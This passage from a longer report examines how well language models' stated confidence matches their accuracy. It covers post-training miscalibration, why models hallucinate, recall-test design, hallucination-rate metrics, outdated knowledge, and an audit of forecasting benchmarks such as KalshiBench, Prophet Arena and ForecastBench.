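Most people use models that have also been through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant and can worsen calibration. In OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the base model's token probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The match was clearly worse after reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the responses they prefer. The released model could still be well calibrated on some material. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave answers an average probability of 0.96, 93% of them were right, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

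Later models show the same damage and give a better idea of its cause. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* compares three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and a version fine-tuned to imitate good responses were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, was significantly miscalibrated. Pretraining and imitation use a kind of score that rewards accurate probabilities, but learning from preferences does not. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) gives an ECE of 0.252 on medical questions for a Llama model with the same two stages of post-training. Using a base model's confidence to adjust the Llama model's confidence reduced the ECE to 0.054. The same method reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070.

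Such large improvements from a simple adjustment suggest that post-training distorts the confidence scale more than it destroys the information behind it. Kadavath and colleagues had also found that changing a single number restored fairly good calibration on several tests in their own models after reinforcement learning. The chat format also distorts confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point to evidence that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's.

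### Why models invent facts

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, 2025) explains why even a well-calibrated base model produces plausible falsehoods, which it calls hallucinations, and why post-training does not remove them.

They start with the task of telling true statements from false ones. Half the statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are random plausible falsehoods. Any language model can do this task by accepting a statement if its probability exceeds a threshold, 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of plausible falsehoods. There are two ways for it to go wrong. If it accepts a falsehood, the model gives that falsehood a probability above the threshold and will sometimes generate it. If it rejects a truth, the model has given that truth too little probability, and the missing probability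 has to be somewhere else. In a calibrated model most of it lies on falsehoods, because they far outnumber truths. Adding the two cases gives

$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where |*V*| is the number of valid statements. The term *δ* is a weak measure of miscalibration: the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero, because otherwise the model could improve its training score just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

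The next step concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so a model either has seen it or has not. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed: the share of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data occur only once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact result, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

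$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; s \;-\; \frac{2}{|E|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

where *s* is the share of facts seen once, *N* is the number of training examples and |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. The correction terms are large unless *N* is very large. With *s* at 0.20 and *δ* at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only about 8%, while a hundred million guarantee 18%.

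A model can state a wrong fact confidently even when its token probabilities are well calibrated. If it has no information about a person's birthday, it can give every date a probability of 1/365, which is perfectly calibrated. But when it has to write a sentence, it picks one date and states it just as it would state Einstein's birthday. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. A user who saw only one of these answers would have had no warning that it was wrong, but a tester who checked whether repeated answers agreed would have.

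Post-training could teach an assistant to avoid these errors by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages that answer. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" scores none. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) adds that the incentive is strongest in multiple-choice tests, where even a random guess among four options scores 0.25 points on average. With open questions, guessing helps only if the model has some idea of the answer.

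Their remedy is to state a penalty in the question. The model should answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a probability *p* of being right, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when *p* exceeds *t*. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, 0.75 gives 3 (the paper prints 2) and 0.9 gives 9. The version of the argument published in Nature, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), calls such tests "open rubric" evaluations and proposes adding them to existing benchmarks.

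The first half of the argument is a set of theorems with strong assumptions: clean training data, test questions drawn from the same distribution as the training questions, and, for the birthday result, one correct answer written in one way. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors under real conditions, so they consider the bound conservative. The second half is an account of incentives supported by the survey of benchmarks, which does not measure how much of a particular model's guessing comes from those incentives. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) offers some experimental support for this account. Giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

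Published replies mostly accept the point about grading but disagree about what better grading could achieve. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that theoretical limits and imperfect data make some hallucination inevitable, and that grading only amplifies it. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise say "I don't know". Such a system would never hallucinate, but it would be of little use for most questions.

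The title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) is confusing because "calibrated" there describes how closely the probabilities of a model's output match the training text. A model that always abstains when unsure is not calibrated in this sense, because abstentions are uncommon in the training text. It can still be calibrated in the sense that matters to a user, where 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

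### Familiar names and missing facts

A model needs some internal signal of which questions it can answer correctly in order to abstain from the others. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described such a signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They traced how features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts) contribute to each answer.

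When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise, the assistant apologised and declined to answer. Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". In the chat format, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer "Basketball".

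The researchers checked this by changing the features directly. When they turned up the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, once chess. It sometimes gave an evasive word such as "Underspecified" when they turned the same features down on the Jordan question.

The model can answer wrongly when it recognizes a name but cannot recall the fact requested. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it answered that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model could not recall the specific fact. Once it had begun to answer, it could only guess a plausible paper from his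 field. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made it refuse.

The evidence comes from a few prompts on one small model, and some of it does not fit the proposed mechanism. Turning up the "unknown name" features did not make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions had to be very strong to have interesting effects. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* provides related evidence from another model. It reports that Llama 3.1 8B internally represents whether a question has an answer, but that this representation is separate from the model's tendency to abstain.

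If the mechanism is general, tests should find that models are most overconfident when recalling obscure facts about well-known people, rather than facts about obscure people.

### Building a recall test

A useful test varies how familiar the name is separately from how familiar the fact is, and includes questions that have no answer.

| Type of question | Example | What a calibrated model should do |
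|---|---|---|
| Common fact | Einstein's birthday | Answer with high confidence |
| Rare fact, obscure name | A birthday given only in one obituary | Abstain or report low confidence |
| Rare fact, familiar name | A minor paper by a famous researcher | Abstain or report low confidence |
| No answer | The birthday of an invented person | Abstain |

Questions of all four types should use the same wording and ask for the same kind of answer, so that only familiarity differs. Before the model answers, the tester can estimate familiarity by counting how often the name and the fact appear together in a large collection of text. Facts that may have changed since the training cutoff belong in a separate test.

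Good unanswerable questions look like ordinary ones. Helmholtz HZI's *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy* relies on the rigid format of species names, which makes a well-constructed false name look authentic. The difficulty with rare facts is being sure of the correct answer. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) solved this by asking 29 models about his own life, so that he could mark their answers with certainty. The limitation is that all the questions concern one person.

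Each question then needs two runs. In one, the model must give its best answer and a confidence, so that ECE, Brier score and AUROC cover every question. In the other, it may abstain, and the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. Measuring calibration only on the questions a model answers when it may abstain would leave out the ones that are hardest for it, making a model that abstains often look better than one that seldom does.

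The four grades in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) work well for marking answers: correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. One of its questions asks for the energy content of a type of coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The tester has to decide in advance whether a partly correct answer counts as 1 or 0 in the calibration scores, because the choice can change a model's ECE.

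Evaluators should report results for unanswerable questions separately. No specific answer to these questions can be right, so a model's overconfidence on them equals its mean confidence. Including them with the other questions could also raise AUROC misleadingly, because a model may assign low confidence to answers about invented names but still be as confident in its wrong answers about real people as in its right ones.

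In the run with penalties, the tester repeats the questions at several confidence thresholds, such as 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. A model that uses its confidence well will abstain more as the threshold rises, and the share of its answers that are right should exceed the threshold each time. If the model answers the same questions at every threshold, the stated penalty does not affect which questions it answers, even if its error rate is low.

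### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

The best-known current test of this kind is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models had no web search and were told to answer only if confident and to prefer abstaining to being wrong. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. A model that declined every question would score zero, and only three of the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025 scored higher than that.

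Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, then added new ones, so scores are not comparable with those from the first version. Across 86 models, scores on the new public and private questions differed by 0.2 points on average, which gives no sign that models had memorised the public ones.

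The figure that attracts most attention is the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly, out of those it did not answer correctly. Because the denominator leaves out every question the model got right, the rate is not the share of all questions answered wrongly or the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

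On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) and Gemini 4 Argon (High) have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion parameters, is third at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads on accuracy, with 79%, and on the main score, with 67. The 12-point difference means that it answered about 12% of all questions incorrectly. Its hallucination rate is about 57%, because those incorrect answers make up about 57% of the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly.

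Fable's hallucination rate is far higher than Carbon's 4%, but about 87% of its answers were right, excluding partly correct ones. Carbon made far fewer errors but also gave fewer correct answers. Its main score can be no higher than the third-place score of 64, so with a 4% hallucination rate it can have answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. Which model is preferable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Fable scores higher if the penalty is one point, but Carbon could easily score higher if it is nine.

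A model may also have a low hallucination rate mainly because it often declines to answer. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, as having the lowest rate of any model on the version of the test then in use, at 1%. The next-lowest rate was 12%. A model that small will know few specialist facts, and a 1% rate means that it declined nearly every question it could not answer correctly.

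The rate can rise even when a model answers more questions correctly. Fable gave incorrect answers to 12% of the questions, out of the 21% it didn't answer correctly, so its rate was 57%. If it had correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of declining them, its rate would have been 12 out of 20, or 60%.

A model can hallucinate less often than another and still be worse calibrated, as in this invented example of two models given the same 1,000 questions. Model A answers them all, always with 90% confidence, and gets 900 right. Model B answers 400, gets 390 right and declines the other 600. When a tester makes Model B answer everything, it gives 75% confidence on the 400 it had chosen to answer and 20% on the 600 it had declined, and it gets 420 of those 600 right.

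| | Correct | Incorrect | Declined | Hallucination rate | ECE when answering everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 900 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Model B | 390 | 10 | 600 | 1.6% | 0.39 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated but has the worst possible hallucination rate. Model B has an excellent hallucination rate but is severely underconfident and withholds 420 correct answers. Model A is not ideal either, because it has the same confidence in every answer, which does not help users find its errors. Still, ranking the models by hallucination rate alone would put them in the wrong order for many uses.

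AA-Omniscience records only whether a model answered and whether the answer was right, so it cannot measure calibration. Artificial Analysis collects confidence scores in another test, HLE-Diamond, which has 500 knowledge questions and 500 reasoning questions in the same format. The company publishes each model's accuracy on the two halves. If it also published ECE and AUROC for each half, readers could directly compare current models' calibration on knowledge and reasoning.

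## Testing confidence on current events and forecasts

A recall test uses settled facts, so each question keeps one correct answer. The study of trivia by Meyer and colleagues, for example, does not cover claims whose truth changes over time. Answers to questions about current events can change, and a model can get these questions wrong because its training data contained little about the event, because the answer has changed since the training cutoff, or because nobody knew the outcome when the model answered.

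| Situation | Example | Good confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A recent event with little coverage in the training data | Who won a regional election two months before the cutoff? | The model's accuracy on events of similar date and prominence |
| A fact that changed after the cutoff | Who coaches Paris Saint-Germain now? | The chance that the model knew the answer at the cutoff and that it still holds |
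| An outcome nobody knows yet | Will parliament pass the bill by December? | The chance of the outcome, given the information available |

A test that mixes forecasts with questions about past events gives a score that is hard to interpret. For instance, 60% confidence may be ideal for a forecast but far too low for the result of an election that the model learned about thoroughly in training.

### Events close to the cutoff

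People keep writing about an event for years, so a model's training data usually contains relatively little about the last months before the cutoff. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, measured the effect with 1,713 questions drawn from news reports between 2021 and 2025, about seven for each week. They chose questions whose answers were hard to guess in advance and told each model to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 2, and the researchers used an algorithm to look for dates when the average grade dropped.

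Together, the grades and abstention rates roughly measure how well a model chooses which questions to answer. If abstentions score zero, the average grade divided by the share of questions attempted is the average grade of the attempted answers.

| Model | Date of events | Abstention | Grade, all questions | Grade, attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | To February 2023 | 29% | 63% | 88% |
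| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2023 to December 2024 | 47% | 47% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | After December 2024 | 95% | 3% | about 50% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | To September 2023 | 6% | 36% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | After September 2023 | 32% | 10% | 14% |

Claude Sonnet 4 had less knowledge of 2023 and 2024 than of earlier years, but it abstained more often, and the answers it did give were about as good. GPT-OSS-120B still attempted two thirds of the questions about events after its knowledge cutoff and earned only 14% of the available marks on them.

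Abstention is an imperfect substitute for stated confidence here, because developers may train a model to decline any question about events after an official cutoff date, even if it could answer correctly. Such training could explain why Claude abstained on 95% of questions about events after December 2024, since Anthropic gives January 2025 as the cutoff. It could not explain why abstention began to rise for events almost two years earlier.

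Models are also unreliable about their own cutoffs. Grok-4 gave November 2023 as its cutoff, although it did well on questions about events up to late 2024. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, nearly three years before the date OpenAI gives. A tester should therefore estimate a model's cutoff from how its accuracy changes with the date of the events, instead of asking the model.

A model may also report remembering an event that it gets wrong. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) asked models about 100 events from before their cutoffs. GPT-5 was right about every event in economics and politics that it reported recalling. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported recognising events in every category, but almost everything they recalled about weather and politics was false. Many of these questions asked for a figure on a particular day, such as the highest temperature in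 Miami on 29 August 2023, which few texts would mention.

The closest measurement of stated confidence on thinly covered facts comes from Kale's set of local Marathi questions. Both models had an expected calibration error of around 0.4 when they stated their confidence before answering. To measure the effect of recency, a tester could ask models how confident they are on news questions with known dates, then calculate overconfidence separately for each quarter before the training cutoff.

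### Facts that changed after the cutoff

A model can remember a fact perfectly and still be wrong because the world has changed. Its confidence should then depend on how often facts of that kind change. If a post changes hands *ρ* times a year on average, and *t* years have passed since the cutoff, a simple estimate is

$$P(\text{right now}) = P(\text{right at the cutoff}) \times e^{-\rho t}$$

For a coaching job that changes hands every two years on average, *ρ* is 0.5. The chance that the same person still holds the job two years after the cutoff is about 37%. If a model's confidence in the coach's name was 95% at the cutoff, it should be about 35% two years later.

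Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' confidence distinguishes outdated facts from current ones. They used 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, with dated histories from Wikidata. They tested six open models with up to nine billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. Token probabilities, variation between sampled answers and other common signals of uncertainty separated outdated facts from current ones with an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.56. (This AUROC does not measure how well the signals separated right answers from wrong ones.) An estimate based only on how often each fact had changed in the past reached 0.71 on the 92% of questions where the fact had changed at least once before the cutoff.

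Confidence was somewhat useful for finding outdated answers. Elbadry and colleagues simulated looking up the 20% of questions on which the model was least certain of its first token. This caught 45% of the outdated answers, while random checking would catch 20%. Selecting questions by their history of changes instead caught 49%. But of the outdated answers that named someone who had left before the cutoff, 31% had higher confidence than the median correct answer. Any confidence threshold that caught these would also reject most of the correct answers.

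The models' internal activity was a better indicator of which facts had changed than their confidence was. Elbadry and colleagues trained a simple classifier on this activity. It detected changed facts with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.93, and looking up the 20% of answers it ranked as most likely to be outdated caught 63% of the outdated ones. The classifier's output was almost unrelated to separate estimates of correctness and uncertainty, but it is unknown whether this is also true for larger models.

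Models sometimes give answers that were already out of date at their training cutoff. Llama 2, with a cutoff of September 2022, named Thomas Tuchel as the coach of Paris Saint-Germain, although he had left before then. Base models showed the same tendency in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). When asked for the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the Summer Olympics, they gave the current answer to 4% of the prompts and a real but older one to 81%, and they never declined to answer.

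Larger chat models also give outdated answers. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5 gave the up-to-date answer to 71% of questions, an outdated one to 15%, and "unknown" to 2.5%. GPT-4o answered "unknown" to 37%, but on the questions it answered, it was right 71% of the time, no better than GPT-5's 73%. Its "unknown" answers were evidently not concentrated on the questions where its knowledge was out of date.

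Outdated knowledge is harder to notice when the question does not mention time. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with a certain level of lead in their blood needed intervention. The model applied an older, less protective US standard and expressed no uncertainty, although the EU had set a stricter limit in February 2024.

To test whether a model's confidence accounts for changes since its training cutoff, a tester can ask each question twice, once about a date before the cutoff and once about today, stating the date both times. The difference in confidence should match the rate at which such facts change. The questions also need to cover facts that could have changed but did not, because otherwise a model could score well by giving low confidence to every answer about the present.

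### What a forecast has to beat

Even the best possible forecasts have a Brier score above zero, because some outcomes stay uncertain however much the forecaster knows, so a raw score has to be compared with something. The simplest comparison is the score from forecasting the base rate, the share of all the questions that resolved "yes", on every question.

The formula that splits the Brier score into outcome variance, sharpness and lack of calibration makes this comparison exact. It is a version of a decomposition that Allan Murphy published in 1973 for weather forecasts. Murphy's names for the parts are uncertainty, resolution and reliability, and confusingly, a lower reliability figure is better. For forecasts sorted into bands it is

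$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{outcome variance}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{o}_b-\bar{o})^2}_{\text{sharpness}} + \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{p}_b-\bar{o}_b)^2}_{\text{lack of calibration}}$$

where *ō* is the base rate, *ō*<sub>b</sub> is the share of events in band *b* that happened, and *p̄*<sub>b</sub> is the average forecast in that band. The formula is exact if all the forecasts in a band are equal, and otherwise a close approximation. Always forecasting the base rate makes the last two parts zero and scores *ō*(1 − *ō*), so a model beats the base rate only if its sharpness is greater than its lack of calibration.

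In this formula, the outcome is whether the event happened, not whether the model's answer was right. A model that gives an event a 10% chance is confidently forecasting that it will not happen. A tester can compare the 10% with how often events given that probability happen, or convert it to 90% confidence in "no" and compare that with how often answers given with that confidence are right. Either method works, but combining the probability from one with the outcome from the other gives a meaningless score.

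### An audit of KalshiBench

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a set of questions from Kalshi, a regulated US market where people trade contracts on future events. The 300 test questions resolved in October and November 2025, after the cutoffs Nel lists for the five models tested. Each model saw the question and the rules for resolving it, but no news or market prices. It had to answer yes or no, then give its confidence, from 0 to 100, that the answer was "yes".

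The published ECEs range from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, and only Claude's Brier score is better than the base rate's. GPT-5.2's most confident forecasts average 96% confidence, but the table gives their accuracy as 33.7%.

That figure does not fit the other results. Multiplying the "accuracy" in each band by its number of forecasts and adding up the totals gives 121 correct answers out of 300, or 40%. But GPT-5.2's overall accuracy was 65.3%, or 196 correct answers. Exactly 121 questions resolved "yes", so the column shows how often the events happened.

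This would be the right way to score a probability of "yes", but GPT-5.2 does not seem to have given one. It answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was probably stating its confidence in the answer it had chosen. If so, a "no" with 95% confidence was scored as a 95% chance that the event would happen. Nel's separate table of error rates supports this reading. GPT-5.2 was wrong on 27.7% of the answers to which it gave more than 90% confidence, so about 72% of them were right, not 34%.

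The same mismatch appears to a lesser extent in three of the other models. Claude mostly followed the instruction.

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50 | Published ECE | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | 73.8% | 69.3% | +4.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | 73.7% | 64.3% | +9.4 points |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | 79.4% | 67.1% | +12.3 points |
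| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | 80.1% | 65.3% | +14.8 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | 81.7% | 65.7% | +16.0 points |

The last column avoids the problem. Recalculating mean confidence from the bands shows that Nel used the stated number or 100 minus that number, whichever was larger. So a "no" with the number 5 and a "no" with the number 95 both count as 95% confidence, which is correct whichever way the model understood the request.

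On this reading, the models were still overconfident, but by much less than the published ECEs suggest, and GPT-5.2 was no longer the worst. Its ECE would be at least 0.148, because ECE cannot be smaller than the overall gap. Combining the error rates with the number of forecasts in each band gives a Brier score of roughly 0.25 instead of the published 0.433. Always forecasting the base rate gives 0.241, so GPT-5.2 would be only slightly worse than that.

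All this is an inference from the published tables, and only the models' individual responses could confirm it. Until someone checks those responses, the published ECEs are not good evidence about any of these models except Claude, and they are not good evidence for Nel's conclusion that longer reasoning made calibration worse.

Even the corrected gaps are imprecise, because with 300 questions chance can shift accuracy by about 5 points in either direction. Claude's measured overconfidence of 4.5 points could therefore be due to chance. The accuracies are also less impressive than they look, because answering "no" to every question would have been right 60% of the time.

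Two simple checks would have exposed the problem early. Testers can confirm that the accuracies in the bands average out to the overall accuracy, and compare the number of "no" answers with the number of probabilities below 50. An even safer method is to ask only for the probability that the event will happen and work out the yes-or-no answer from it.

### Three thousand Polymarket questions

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) showed six models only the questions from 3,000 resolved markets on Polymarket, another prediction market, and asked only for a probability. On the roughly 1,500 questions that resolved after June 2025, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. The larger of two Qwen2.5 models scored 0.210, too close to the base rate to distinguish, and the smaller scored 0.234, significantly worse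 than the base rate.

The Claude models had a real but small advantage over the base rate, and newer versions did not increase it. Opus 4.6 did worse than Opus 4.1 on the same questions by 0.009, a small but significant difference.

The Murphy decomposition of the Brier score helps compare these results with KalshiBench. Li and colleagues report the components for "Opus" without specifying the version. Claude's bands on KalshiBench are detailed enough to calculate the same components, which add up to the published Brier score.

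| Forecasts | Outcome variance | Sharpness | Lack of calibration | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, KalshiBench | 0.241 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.227 |
| Claude Opus, Polymarket, after June 2025 | 0.215 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 0.193 |
| Claude Opus, Polymarket, before 2025 | 0.233 | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.207 |

Claude's Brier score is much better on the later Polymarket questions than on KalshiBench, but its sharpness was the same on both. About three quarters of the difference comes from outcome variance, which depends only on the questions, and the rest comes from calibration. ECE averages the gaps in the bands, while the lack of calibration averages their squares, so with the same bands, ECE can be at most the square root of the lack of calibration. Opus's ECE on the later Polymarket questions is therefore at most about 0.11, close to Claude's 0.120 on KalshiBench.

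Scores differed more between topics than between Claude versions. Opus 4.1, for example, had a Brier score of 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports. This does not prove that it forecasts weather better, because topics also differ in how often the answer is "yes". If only one weather question in ten resolves "yes", a constant forecast of 10% already scores 0.09. Li and colleagues compare models with the base rate for the whole period, not for each topic. Some topics also have few questions. The geopolitics scores, 0.102 for Opus 4.1 and 0.229 for Opus 4.6, are based on only 34.

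All four Claude models scored slightly better on the later questions than on those that resolved before 2025, although their training data could have contained the earlier outcomes. The Qwen models serve as a control, because Li and colleagues place both periods after Qwen's October 2023 cutoff. Qwen's scores improved by 0.021 and 0.030, and Claude's by 0.010 to 0.031. The later questions therefore seem to have been easier for every model, and the Claude models show little sign of having remembered the earlier outcomes. In the decomposition for Opus, sharpness was lower and calibration was better on the later questions, though the confidence intervals overlap for both.

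The later period also doesn't fall entirely after every model's cutoff. Of Sonnet 4.6's 1,152 later questions, 488 resolved before its cutoff of January 2026. Opus 4.1, whose cutoff was March 2025, is a better test of events after the cutoff, and it had the best score of the four.

The models also made more similar errors on the later questions, where the average correlation between two Claude models' squared errors was 0.75, up from 0.53. Agreement between several Claude models about a future event is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

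### Why Prophet Arena found good calibration

Yang, Mahns and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion in Prophet Arena, which also uses Kalshi questions and covers 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025. OpenAI's o3 had the best ECE of the 23 models and settings, at 0.030, and DeepSeek-R1 had the worst, at 0.165. Treating its prices as probabilities gives the market an ECE of 0.069, and 18 of the 23 had a lower one.

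These results conflict with KalshiBench mainly because these models had seen the prices. Every model received the current Kalshi prices and the same news reports, which another model had found on the web. A model that copied the price would have had about the same ECE as the market. The result therefore shows that models could often improve the calibration of a forecast they were given, not that they could produce a better one on their own. They improved the Brier score much less. GPT-5 had the best score, 0.184 compared with 0.187 for the market, and the confidence intervals overlap.

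The scoring differed too. In Prophet Arena, models give the probability of "yes" and are scored on that probability, which avoids the apparent mix-up in KalshiBench. Prophet Arena also splits each event into separate yes-or-no questions, more than 50 on average. A championship has one question for each team, and all but one must resolve "no". A model can correctly give most of these teams a chance near zero, which may lower the ECE. The two tests also used different models, and three quarters of Prophet Arena's events were about sports.

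On a sample of 100 events, Yang, Mahns and colleagues also compared ways of obtaining the probability. Rewording the request changed the Brier score by at most about 0.01. Asking for a plain yes or no ten times and using the share of "yes" answers worsened the score by 0.05 to 0.07 for all five models. This is to be expected, because a model that gives an event a 70% chance may well answer "yes" all ten times, so the consistency of its answers to a forecasting question can be very different from the chance of the event. Averaging the probability of "yes" with one minus the probability of "no" reduced ECE for four of the five models.

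### What news and prices add

In the same sample, retrieval, or finding outside information and adding it to the prompt, improved forecasts on average. Average Brier scores were worst with neither news nor prices, better with news alone, better still with prices alone, and best with both. Adding news to prices improved the average only slightly but made results more consistent between models. News helped more in politics than in sports or entertainment, and it sometimes made a forecast worse.

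These are Brier scores, so we can't tell from them how much of the improvement came from better calibration and how much from greater sharpness. A tester can separate the two by asking for each forecast with and without retrieval and applying the Murphy decomposition to both sets. Both versions of a forecast have to be made at the same time, because forecasting gets easier as an event approaches. In Prophet Arena, several leading models did better than the market long before an event, but the market overtook them in the final hours.

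When the prompt included news and market prices, models usually gave less extreme probabilities than the market. Yang, Mahns and colleagues call this conservative, based on events that happened. Any forecaster who moves high prices towards the middle will look too cautious on such events. The same caution improves forecasts of events that the market expected but that did not happen, so judging whether the models are too cautious requires both kinds of event.

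### ForecastBench and the human comparison

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. It continuously adds questions from prediction markets and data series such as economic statistics. In an earlier comparison, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that models would catch up in late 2026.

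AI models may have matched superforecasters on the ForecastBench test by July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this reliance on old human predictions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extrapolates from another platform, Metaculus, and puts the best AI systems in July 2026 at about 31 on a scale where top professional forecasters score 36.

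The results also depend on the type of question. On market questions alone, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported Brier scores of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system in April 2026. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared ForecastBench entrants' forecasts with the market prices they had received. Of the 527 forecasters scored by 11 August 2026, 442 did worse on these market questions than they would have by copying the price. None had reliably beaten the price, though one AI system and the superforecasters came close.

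This makes the market price a much harder standard than the base rate, and it favors any model with access to that price. A good rank on ForecastBench doesn't by itself show good calibration, since the Brier score also rewards sharpness.

Testing on past events is faster than waiting for new ones, but a search can return pages written after the outcome. A leaked answer makes a forecast more confident and more accurate, so it can also make calibration look good. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, compared with 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of search results. They also tested the system on 64 live markets, too few to distinguish its accuracy from that of the market consensus. The safest test records every forecast, along with the news and prices the model saw, before the event happens.

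## Testing confidence on reasoning tasks

A trivia answer usually depends on one fact, which the model either recalls or does not. An answer in mathematics or logic depends on a chain of steps, and a mistake in any of them can make it wrong. Suppose a problem takes twenty steps and a model gets each step right 97% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all twenty are right is

$$0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$$

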